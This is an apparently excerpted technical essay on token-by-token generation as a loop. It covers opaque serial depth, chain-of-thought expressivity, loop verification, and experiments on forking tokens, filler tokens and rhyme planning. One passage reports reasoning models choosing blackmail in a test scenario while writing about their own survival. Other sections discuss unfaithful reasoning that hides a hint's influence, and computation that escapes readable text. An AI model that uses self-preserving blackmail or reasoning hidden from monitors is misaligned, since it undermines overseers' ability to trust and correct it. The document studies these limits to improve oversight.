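After each pass, the outside program checks whether the chosen token is the stop token, and either returns the text or runs another pass. This check is a branch in the strict sense, like line 4 of the ten-line program. Without it, the number of passes would be known in advance, and an analyst could unroll the loop completely. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats the generation of a fixed number of tokens as one large circuit with a copy of the network for each token.

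The text carries the state from one step to the next. A program for Euclid's algorithm overwrites its two variables in every round, but a language model only appends to the text, so the old values remain there and attention has to locate the two current ones.

| Test | One forward pass | Token-by-token generation |
|---|---|---|
| selection | no, apart from expert routing | yes for the stop token, disputed for other tokens |
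| repetition | no, the length of the text fixes it | yes, if a stop token can end the text |
| carried state | nothing repeats | yes, the growing text |

### What crosses from one pass to the next

Programs that generate text keep a KV cache, which stores the keys and values that each attention layer computed for earlier positions. Each new pass then computes only the newest position, instead of running the whole text through the network again.

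The cache carries far more information than the new token, but a pass can't use it freely. The blogger nostalgebraist explains why in *information flow in transformers* by comparing the cache to a series of memory blocks, one per attention layer. Each pass goes through the blocks in order. At each block, it writes an entry for its own position, reads the entries for all positions so far, and moves on without returning.

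Suppose one pass computes a result 80% of the way through the layers. The next pass can read that result only once it is also 80% of the way through, although the result was in memory before it started. The restriction exists for training. Because no layer depends on the output of a later one, the network can process all positions of a known text in parallel, one layer at a time, and get the same results as it would one token at a time.

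Information in the cache can move to later positions and later layers, but not to earlier layers. A chain of dependent steps that relies only on the cache can therefore go through at most L layers, where L is the number of layers in the model, however long the text is. Only the emitted token can carry information from the last layer to the first layer of the next pass. If the model generates T tokens, a chain that uses them can go through up to about T·L layers. For GPT-3, that is 96 layers in one pass and 96,000 over 1,000 tokens.

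In the example, the model may compute the remainder 12 only in its last few layers. If it had to get 12 from the cache, it would have almost no layers left for dividing 18 by 12. Once 12 is in the text, the model can use all its layers for the next division. Biran and colleagues got a similar effect by manually copying a vector from a late layer back to an earlier one.

Each token carries little information, though. A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys at most about 16 bits, whereas GPT-3's state at each position has 12,288 numbers. If a result doesn't fit into one token, the model has to spread it over several or leave part of it in the cache, where only layers after the one that computed it can use it.

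Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a token. They count simple operations instead of layers, because it isn't always clear what a layer is. Their upper limit on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 27B is 11,322 + 20·log₂T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length, so a longer text barely deepens a single pass. Across 1,000 generated tokens, a chain could reach about 11.7 million operations, but it would have to pass through a written token at least once every 11,662 operations.

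This helps an analyst only if the tokens mean what they appear to mean. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-made material and nobody has since directly modified the model to use it as a code for something else. Tokens still count as readable under this rule even if ordinary training later garbles the model's reasoning. The depth figure therefore limits how much serial computation can happen between tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand them.

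Some designs pass more information between steps than a single token can carry. In COCONUT, the network feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. This is still a loop, but its state is no longer text, so the chain of computation without readable text grows with every step. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000 by their measure, and they calculate that even fairly small models that reason in vectors would far exceed this.

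### One loop is enough

Generation is a single loop around a forward pass, which has no open-ended loops of its own. Any program, even one full of nested loops and jumps, can be rewritten in this form.

Leroy (2024), in *The birth of control structures*, a lecture at the Collège de France, gives a short proof. Number the program's basic blocks and reserve 0 for the end. Introduce a variable `pc`, and replace every jump to block k with the assignment `pc = k`. Then put the blocks into a `switch` on `pc` and repeat the `switch` until `pc` is 0. Applied to the ten-line program, this gives:

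```
pc = 1
while pc != 0:
  switch (pc):
    1: total = 0; i = 0;              pc = 2
    2: x = a[i];                      pc = 6 if x == 0 else 3
    3:                                pc = 5 if x > 0 else 4
    4: x = -x;                        pc = 5
    5: total = total + x; i = i + 1;  pc = 2
    6: result = total;                pc = 0
```

The name `pc` stands for program counter, the part of a processor that holds the address of the next instruction. (Linearized programs, like those the M/o/Vfuscator produces, go one step further and remove the `switch` as well.)

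Programmers often credit this theorem to a 1966 paper by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini. According to Leroy, they proved a different result, with several loops, and the short proof comes from a letter that D. C. Cooper published in 1967. David Harel, in a 1980 article on folk theorems, traced the idea to Stephen Kleene's 1936 work. Kleene's normal form theorem states that a program can compute any computable function by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes a test, then computing the answer from that number. The test and the final step need only loops whose length is known in advance. Generation similarly repeats a pass of known length until a stop token appears.

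The rewritten program isn't necessarily easier to understand. Donald Knuth objected that the original structure disappears completely. In a 1968 letter against the `goto` statement, which Leroy also discusses, Edsger Dijkstra argued that a variable's value means something only to a reader who knows how far the run has progressed. In a well-structured program, the reader can describe this progress by the current line and the number of rounds each surrounding loop has completed. With unrestricted jumps, the reader may have only a count of all the steps since the start, which Dijkstra called "utterly unhelpful".

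A token's position in a generated text is only a count of the tokens up to that point. If a model is writing token 412, an analyst can't tell from the number whether the model is checking a result or starting on a new case, and has to work that out from the text or the activations.

A standard method of proof can fail even on a program with a single loop. *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* describes a program with one loop and three variables that never finishes if all three start at 0, but no invariant that a computer could check is enough to prove this.

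### What chain of thought makes possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can serve as the loop body, which the one-loop theorem doesn't establish. They asked what a fixed transformer can compute if it writes a certain number of tokens before its answer. Their main result is that a suitable transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time.

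Each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. Since the tape itself isn't stored anywhere, the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol under the head at each step:

1. It adds up all the head's moves so far, which gives the current position.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote then.

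The second stage is complicated by the fact that attention computes averages instead of sums. If the tape head is three cells to the right of its start, its average move is 3/10 after ten steps but 3/20 after twenty, so the same position is represented by different values. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization. At step 10, the network forms the vector (3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10) and rescales it to length 1, which gives about (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). At step 20, rescaling (3/20, 1/20, −3/20, −1/20) gives the same vector, so attention can match the two positions exactly.

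They also proved limits in the other direction. If a transformer writes t tokens on an input of length n, an ordinary program can do the same work in roughly t² + n² steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta list these results together with later ones:

| Tokens before the answer, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | at most problems in TC0 |
| about log n | still at most problems in TC0 |
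| about n | every finite automaton, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| unlimited, with a stop token | anything a computer can solve |

A chain of thought therefore has to grow with the problem to be of much use. A transformer probably can't track five cups through n swaps in one forward pass for arbitrarily large n, but it can do so with a chain of thought only about n tokens long.

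*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers whose numbers have a fixed count of bits. It proves that T tokens are enough to compute anything that a logic circuit with T gates can compute, provided the vectors get slightly longer as the text does. The paper also reports experiments with transformers trained on four tasks, three of which, including tracking permutations, probably require many steps in sequence. For these three, a few layers were enough when the transformers wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps they needed many layers or failed altogether.

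The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also used an idealized form of attention and a modified normalization, although Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine. The simulations work only if every token is correct. If each token independently had a 99.9% chance of being correct, a run of 1,000 tokens would be error-free only 37% of the time.

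Rice's theorem applies again under the same idealized conditions. If a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, no general procedure can determine whether a given prompt will ever lead to a stop token.

### How the number of rounds affects verification

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show how quickly verification gets harder as a loop is allowed more rounds. They study a ReLU network N with layers only four units wide, which takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four numbers in the same range. The output becomes the next input:

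x_{k+1} = N(x_k).

They ask whether any starting point in a given region leads to a given target region within T rounds. The answer depends on how the limit T is written, because complexity is measured relative to the length of the problem's description:

| Limit on rounds | Complexity |
|---|---|
| in unary (1,000 takes 1,000 marks) | NP-complete |
| in binary (1,000 takes ten digits) | NEXP-complete |
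| no limit | undecidable |

If the limit on rounds is written in unary, the description is at least as long as the number of rounds, so an analyst can unroll the loop into an ordinary network of similar size. The problem is then in the same class as verifying a single pass. If the limit is written in binary, 100 digits allow about 10^30 rounds, and the unrolled network would be far too large to write down. NEXP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and some of them are provably outside NP. Without a limit, the question is undecidable even for a single starting point.

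The proof again simulates a Turing machine, this time by storing its tape in the digits of numbers. One of the four numbers holds the tape to the left of the head, and another holds the machine's state and the rest of the tape. The encoding uses base 4 and writes each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375 in decimal. To remove the first symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 0.13 in base 4, or 0.4375 in decimal.

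The encoding uses only the base-4 digits 1 and 3, which leaves a gap between numbers that begin with 1 (from 1/4 to 1/2) and numbers that begin with 3 (from 3/4 to 1). A ReLU network can't make sudden jumps, but it can read the first digit by changing its output gradually across this gap. Binary digits wouldn't work because the first digit changes abruptly at 1/2.

However, a verifier asks about every point in a region, and most points aren't valid tapes. The fourth number is there to deal with these. It starts at 0, rises as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and never falls again. The target region accepts only points where it is still 0. (The third number is scratch space.)

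Either width or depth is enough to make verifying a network NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, if that layer can be wide. Bournez and colleagues' results show that keeping a network narrow doesn't make it easy to verify either, but their conclusion that verification gets harder with depth or the number of steps, and not with width, is too broad. In their setting, going beyond NP takes a loop that runs for far more rounds than there are symbols in its description.

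It is also unclear how much this applies to language models. Bournez and colleagues built their networks by hand and acknowledge that worst-case results don't explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. Their networks have no attention, and extending the results to transformers is an open problem. The simulation also needs exact numbers, because every shift of the tape multiplies any error by 4. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about 12 base-4 digits, so rounding would ruin the simulation after about a dozen shifts.

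Text generation avoids this last problem because every token comes from a fixed list, so small numerical errors disappear unless they change which token the program chooses. In this respect, a loop that passes text suits long computations better than one that passes activations directly.

### The same code at every step

A skeptic could object that generation branches only at the stop token. Every pass runs the same instructions with the same parameters, so the token 12 is only an input that leads to different results.

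The objection is correct about the network's code, but it would also apply to a processor. A processor repeats one cycle, in which it fetches the instruction that the program counter points to, carries it out and updates the counter. The circuitry is the same in every cycle, and the program counter is a stored number. Programmers still speak of branches because they are describing the program that the processor runs. Similarly, the branches of the ten-line program become ordinary assignments to `pc` in its `switch` version. Whether a decision counts as control flow or data flow therefore depends on which level one describes. Generation can have a great deal of control flow in the procedure in the text, even though it has little in the network's instructions.

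The objection is stronger for analysis. If `pc` is 5, an analyst knows which line runs next and can ignore the others. If a model writes "Case 2: x is negative", the analyst learns which case comes next, but the following pass still uses every attention head and neuron, and nothing marks the ones that handle negative numbers. A decision can also be computed in the model's activations without appearing in the text, and later passes can read it from the cache.

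Some tokens do determine which code runs. When a model writes a request to search the web or run a program, the software around it detects the request and calls the corresponding tool. This is ordinary branching, but it happens outside the network.

### The finite context

Another objection is that real models can't run forever. GPT-3 reads at most 2,048 tokens, so it has to stop after about that many passes unless it drops earlier text. An analyst could in principle unroll the process into one long program with an exit after each pass. That program's behavior is decidable, so the theorems about Turing machines don't strictly apply.

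All of this is also true of physical computers. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has a finite number of possible memory states, about 2 to the power of 69 billion, yet its programs clearly contain loops and branches. The repetition test is whether the number of rounds depends on the data, and that number doesn't have to be unlimited. If the ten-line program could only accept lists of up to thirty numbers, it would still have a loop.

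A finite context length rules out undecidability in theory but may not make the analysis practical. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a modern context length, and unrolling that many passes would produce an enormous program.

A model can also keep working after its context is full. Sheffield and colleagues mention agents that replace the old text with a summary and continue from there. The total number of passes then has no fixed limit. If only the context carries over and the model always chooses the top-scoring token, it must eventually stop or start repeating itself, because the number of possible texts is finite, though enormous. If the agent also keeps notes in files, it can avoid repeating itself until the disk is full.

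## Experiments on branching and repetition in generated text

Token-by-token generation can pass all three tests for control flow, but a trained model may not use its text for control flow. It could write plausible steps and compute the answer without using them. To check whether models use the steps they write, researchers have trained small transformers on tasks with a known loop and rerun larger models from the middle of their own answers.

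### A loop learned in training

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, in *Iteration Head* (2024), studied tasks that a programmer would write as

```
s = initial state
for x in sequence:
    s = F(s, x)
return s
```

For parity, F is XOR. Each training text lists the inputs x₁ to x_L, then a marker for the end of the input, then the states s₁ to s_L. The model therefore writes down the state after every round. To write s_t it needs the previous state, which is the token it has just written, and x_t, which is somewhere back in the input. The researchers worked out how two layers with one attention head each could find it:

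1. The first head attends to the end-of-input marker and copies its position.
2. The first MLP subtracts this from the current position and adds 1, which gives t.
3. The second head attends to position t and copies x_t.
4. The second MLP computes F(s_{t−1}, x_t), the next state.

Suppose the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 are in positions 1 to 4 and the marker is in position 5. The model has already written the states 1 and 1 in positions 6 and 7. For the third state it computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, fetches the third bit, and gets 1 XOR 1 = 0.

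Transformers trained on up to 32 inputs developed this pattern, which the researchers call an iteration head. Restricting the heads to the predicted positions left accuracy perfect, and blocking either one reduced it to near chance. For inputs of a given length, the attention pattern was practically the same whatever the bits were. Attention thus acts as the loop counter and the second MLP as the loop body. The two parts are separable, since a model trained to copy bits reached 100% accuracy on parity in fewer than 20 passes through the data when Cabannes and colleagues retrained only its second MLP.

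Training didn't always produce this circuit. Some models with shorter vectors learned a variant in which the second head attends only to every other input. In one such setting, models that gave the parity directly did better than models that wrote out the states, presumably because counting the ones is easier than subtracting positions.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined the loop body on a harder task, tracking a state with 60 possible values, each an ordering of five objects. There are 3,600 combinations of state and input, and 60 of them lead to each new state. In the last MLP of a GPT-2-style model, 90% of the neurons were each active mainly on combinations leading to one particular new state. About 15% of the neurons matched their 60 combinations perfectly. This MLP is close to a lookup table and much easier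 to read than most trained MLPs.

Changing a written value is a more direct way to test whether later steps use it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to write out long multiplication. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the calculation of 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as a program would. But when they changed a carry in a multiplication by 1, the model wrote the altered digit and then still gave the correct product. It had apparently learned to copy the number being multiplied and ignore the carry.

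In all these experiments, the training texts already contained the loop in explicit form. The experiments show that transformers can learn to run a loop through the tokens they generate, but a large model reasoning in ordinary prose has no such template to follow.

### Sampling the possible continuations

An analyst studying branches would like to know what the model would have written if one token had been different. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^T texts of length T, or about 10^4,699 for 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,000. This path explosion is harder to prune than the one in compiled programs, because a symbolic execution engine can discard paths with contradictory conditions, whereas the softmax gives every text a probability above zero. Researchers therefore sample continuations instead of listing them.

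Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model:

1. They generated one answer by always taking the top-scoring token, and recorded the likeliest alternatives at each position.
2. At each position, they took every token with a probability of at least 5%, attached it to the text up to that point, and had the model write 30 continuations.
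3. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation.
4. They averaged the answers at each position, weighted by probability. This gives the chance of each final answer as of that point in the text.
5. They tested statistically whether these chances changed abruptly anywhere.

Analyzing each text took about a million tokens and cost around $2, so the experiment covered only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

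| Task | Texts with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| multiple-choice math problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| school math problems (GSM8k) | 27% |
| short stories with two possible endings | 7% |
| tracking coin flips | 0% |

One question involved an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model began naming the actress and wrote "Mia". After that, the model was nearly certain to answer Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. A name is a natural place for a branch, but other branches occurred in more surprising places. In one math problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add a detail that the solution didn't need.

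A forking token resembles a branch on a random number, because the text that follows depends on which token is sampled. Resampling therefore describes the range of runs a model might produce, and an analyst can't see from a single run where the others would have diverged. With greedy decoding, the same question always gets the same text.

### Which sentences matter

The number of tokens this method generates grows roughly with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more starting points and more left to write from each. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model whose answers averaged 4,208 tokens. Writing 100 continuations from every token would take about 885 million tokens per answer if each continuation ended about where the original did. The researchers started from each sentence instead, which reduces this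 to about 30 million.

To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the final answers of 100 continuations that kept it with those of 100 that began just before it and so replaced it. From the second group, they used only continuations whose replacement differed in meaning, because a paraphrase doesn't test the sentence's effect. The score is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers, which measures how much they differ and is zero if they are the same.

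Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than calculations and recalled facts. In a test that needed less compute, the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and demanded an answer, and by this measure calculations had the most effect. Both results make sense if planning sentences act as branches and calculations act as the straight-line code that follows. A calculation brings the model closer to the answer, but once the plan is fixed, the model would nearly always have done that calculation anyway.

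The sample was small, with 20 answers to ten math problems that the researchers had chosen because the model solved them only 25–75% of the time. They also looked for signs of a sentence's importance that take less compute to measure than resampling, and found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often plans or checks. The attention a sentence received from these heads had a correlation of only 0.22 with its measured effect on later sentences, so attention is a poor substitute for resampling.

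When a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same thing later, just as it may compensate for a deleted attention head. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled again each time the deleted content came back and counted how many attempts it took to remove it. They also found that sentences written by hand or taken from another model had little effect on the outcome, whereas replacements sampled from the model itself could change it substantially. Earlier experiments that inserted handwritten sentences may therefore have underestimated how much the text affects the outcome.

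### Uncertainty as a sign of a fork

Resampling would be unnecessary if the forks could be identified from the scores of a single run. One score that might identify them is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p. It is 0 when one token has probability 1, and 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of an argument. The lowest-entropy tokens mostly completed words or formulas. Making the model's choices less random at high-entropy tokens lowered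 its scores much more than doing so at the other tokens.

The researchers then trained models by reinforcement learning, using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when trained on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter one gained 11 points on the 2025 problems. Training on the other 80% worked badly. A token that already has a probability close to 1 contributes almost nothing to such training, which explains part of these results but wouldn't explain why the larger model improved.

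High entropy can also mean that a model has several ways to say the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) cites the choice between "company" and "company's" as a false fork found by entropy. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares entropy with a method that interrupts the model at each line break, asks for its answer, and looks for places where the answer changes. In one worked example, the researchers estimated the chance of a correct final answer at 128 line breaks by sampling 16 continuations from each. Changes in this chance added up to 1.56 across the ten places chosen by the answer method, compared with 0.44 across the ten chosen by entropy. Six of the places chosen by entropy came after the outcome was already settled. A signal based on changing answers beat entropy in all eight combinations of model and benchmark that the paper tested.

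Which tokens typically count as forks depends on the method used to find them. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) picks forks by the model's confidence. On AIME problems, its most common forks were variables, digits and signs like "=" and "+", and 83% of its forks fell in or right after a key step. So entropy gives an analyst a list of candidate forks, many of which are harmless choices of wording.

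### Text written after the answer has settled

Reasoning models often reach their final answer well before their written reasoning ends, so the last steps matter less than they would if the text were the program. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) tested three open reasoning models by cutting off their reasoning after each sentence and forcing an answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and in gpt-oss-20b the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13–23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Much of the remaining text consisted of doubts and checks that left the answer unchanged.

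They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. With 20% of the numbers altered, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the jump and in 95% if they came after it. With half the numbers altered after the jump, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the researchers overstate their result when they describe the later text as having little to no influence. This text evidently still affects the answer, and a check can be useful even if it finds no error and changes nothing.

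In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, for which they thought thorough resampling would take too much compute. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's activations, and compared them with a separate model that could only read the text. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes predicted the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text-reading model improved at more similar rates. The gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1, but 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Stopping generation as soon as the probe was confident cut the number of tokens by 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

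Boppana and colleagues attributed the difference to difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Both may be right, since Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the models could answer without reasoning. A probe can easily confuse information about the final answer with information about what the model is about to write, and *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the two.

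### Reasons that don't match the cause

Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which the rate at which reasoning models mentioned such hints was often below 20%, though much higher in some settings. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that earlier studies each covered only two to four models.

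Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They found 40 questions on which a hint made a 14-billion-parameter model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, cut it off after each sentence in turn, and let the model continue from there with the hint removed from the question. The more of the text they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint shifted many small choices rather than causing a branch at a single sentence. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

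The reasons a model states may also have little effect on what it does. In a test scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, four reasoning models wrote sentences about their own survival. Macar and colleagues eliminated these sentences within one to four attempts, which barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared 16 frontier models by how often a written step was necessary for the answer. On sentiment and school math questions, fewer than 18% of the steps in general-purpose models were necessary. For OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks but 24% on medical questions. A low figure doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the steps it writes, because a model that can easily redo a missing step will give the same answer without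 it.

### Filler tokens

The clearest cases of computation without readable steps use filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, placed between the question and the answer. A 2023 test on commercial models found no benefit from replacing their reasoning with dots. Some newer models do benefit, without any training for it. Brauer and colleagues measured this on two large open models:

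| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| add a number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| find a letter in a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |

In one problem, the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers applied the unembedding to the states at the dots and could usually read the first number at early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. The model also used information held at the dots. In the version with a single recalled fact, copying the cached keys and values at the dots from one problem into another raised the first problem's answer from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that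 answer outright 13% of the time.

The filler dots only give each layer more positions to work with. They don't create a loop, because they are the same for every question and so can't carry results back to the first layer. The measurements on the equations are consistent with this. With dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

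A higher score doesn't by itself prove that a model is reasoning at the filler positions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. In one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when the filler positions couldn't attend to the question, so those positions can't have been used to work on it. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the best type and amount of filler also varied among smaller open models.

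Analysts can recover some of what the text leaves out. Brauer and colleagues had a language model interpret the most likely tokens at the filler positions, and it identified the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases. But their tasks used facts and numbers that have names in the vocabulary, and there may be no such names for a half-formed plan or a vague suspicion.

### Planning ahead

A model can also select a word in one pass and write it many tokens later. Rhyming couplets can test this. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." It could select "night" only when it reaches the end of the line, or before it starts the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhymes before it began the second line of a couplet.

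*What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, it generates intermediate words that lead to the rhyme. The paper reports evidence of planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning in the Qwen-3 family. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the represented rhyme changed the word they eventually wrote. When the researchers removed the intervention but kept the words leading up to the rhyme, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had evidently done little to prepare for the new one.

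The papers disagree partly because they use different tests. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the model's state changes that rhyme. Only a change in the rhyme shows that the model uses the plan. When it does, the choice of rhyme stays in the cache for a whole line of text, so someone reading only the words would think the branch happened later than it did.

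### A record of state

*State over Tokens* (2025) treats the tokens of written reasoning as state, meaning what the next pass needs in order to continue. This is more accurate than treating them as a log of what the model did. Many different computations can produce the same state, so the state doesn't reveal which one took place. Most of the computation in each pass also never appears in the text.

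A trace of tokens is closer to a list of values that a program saved than to a debugger's trace, which lists every instruction that ran. It doesn't record the code that produced the values or whether anything read them later. An analyst knows that every later pass had access to these tokens, and can test what they do by changing them. Zhu and colleagues changed one number at a time, and Macar and colleagues changed one sentence at a time.

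The trace is most informative when a task needs more dependent steps than one pass can perform, because the model must then rely on the text. This is consistent with the finding that the text matches the activations more closely on hard science questions than on easy recall. On easy questions, the model can compute the answer in a few passes, and the written steps may only describe how someone might have reached it.
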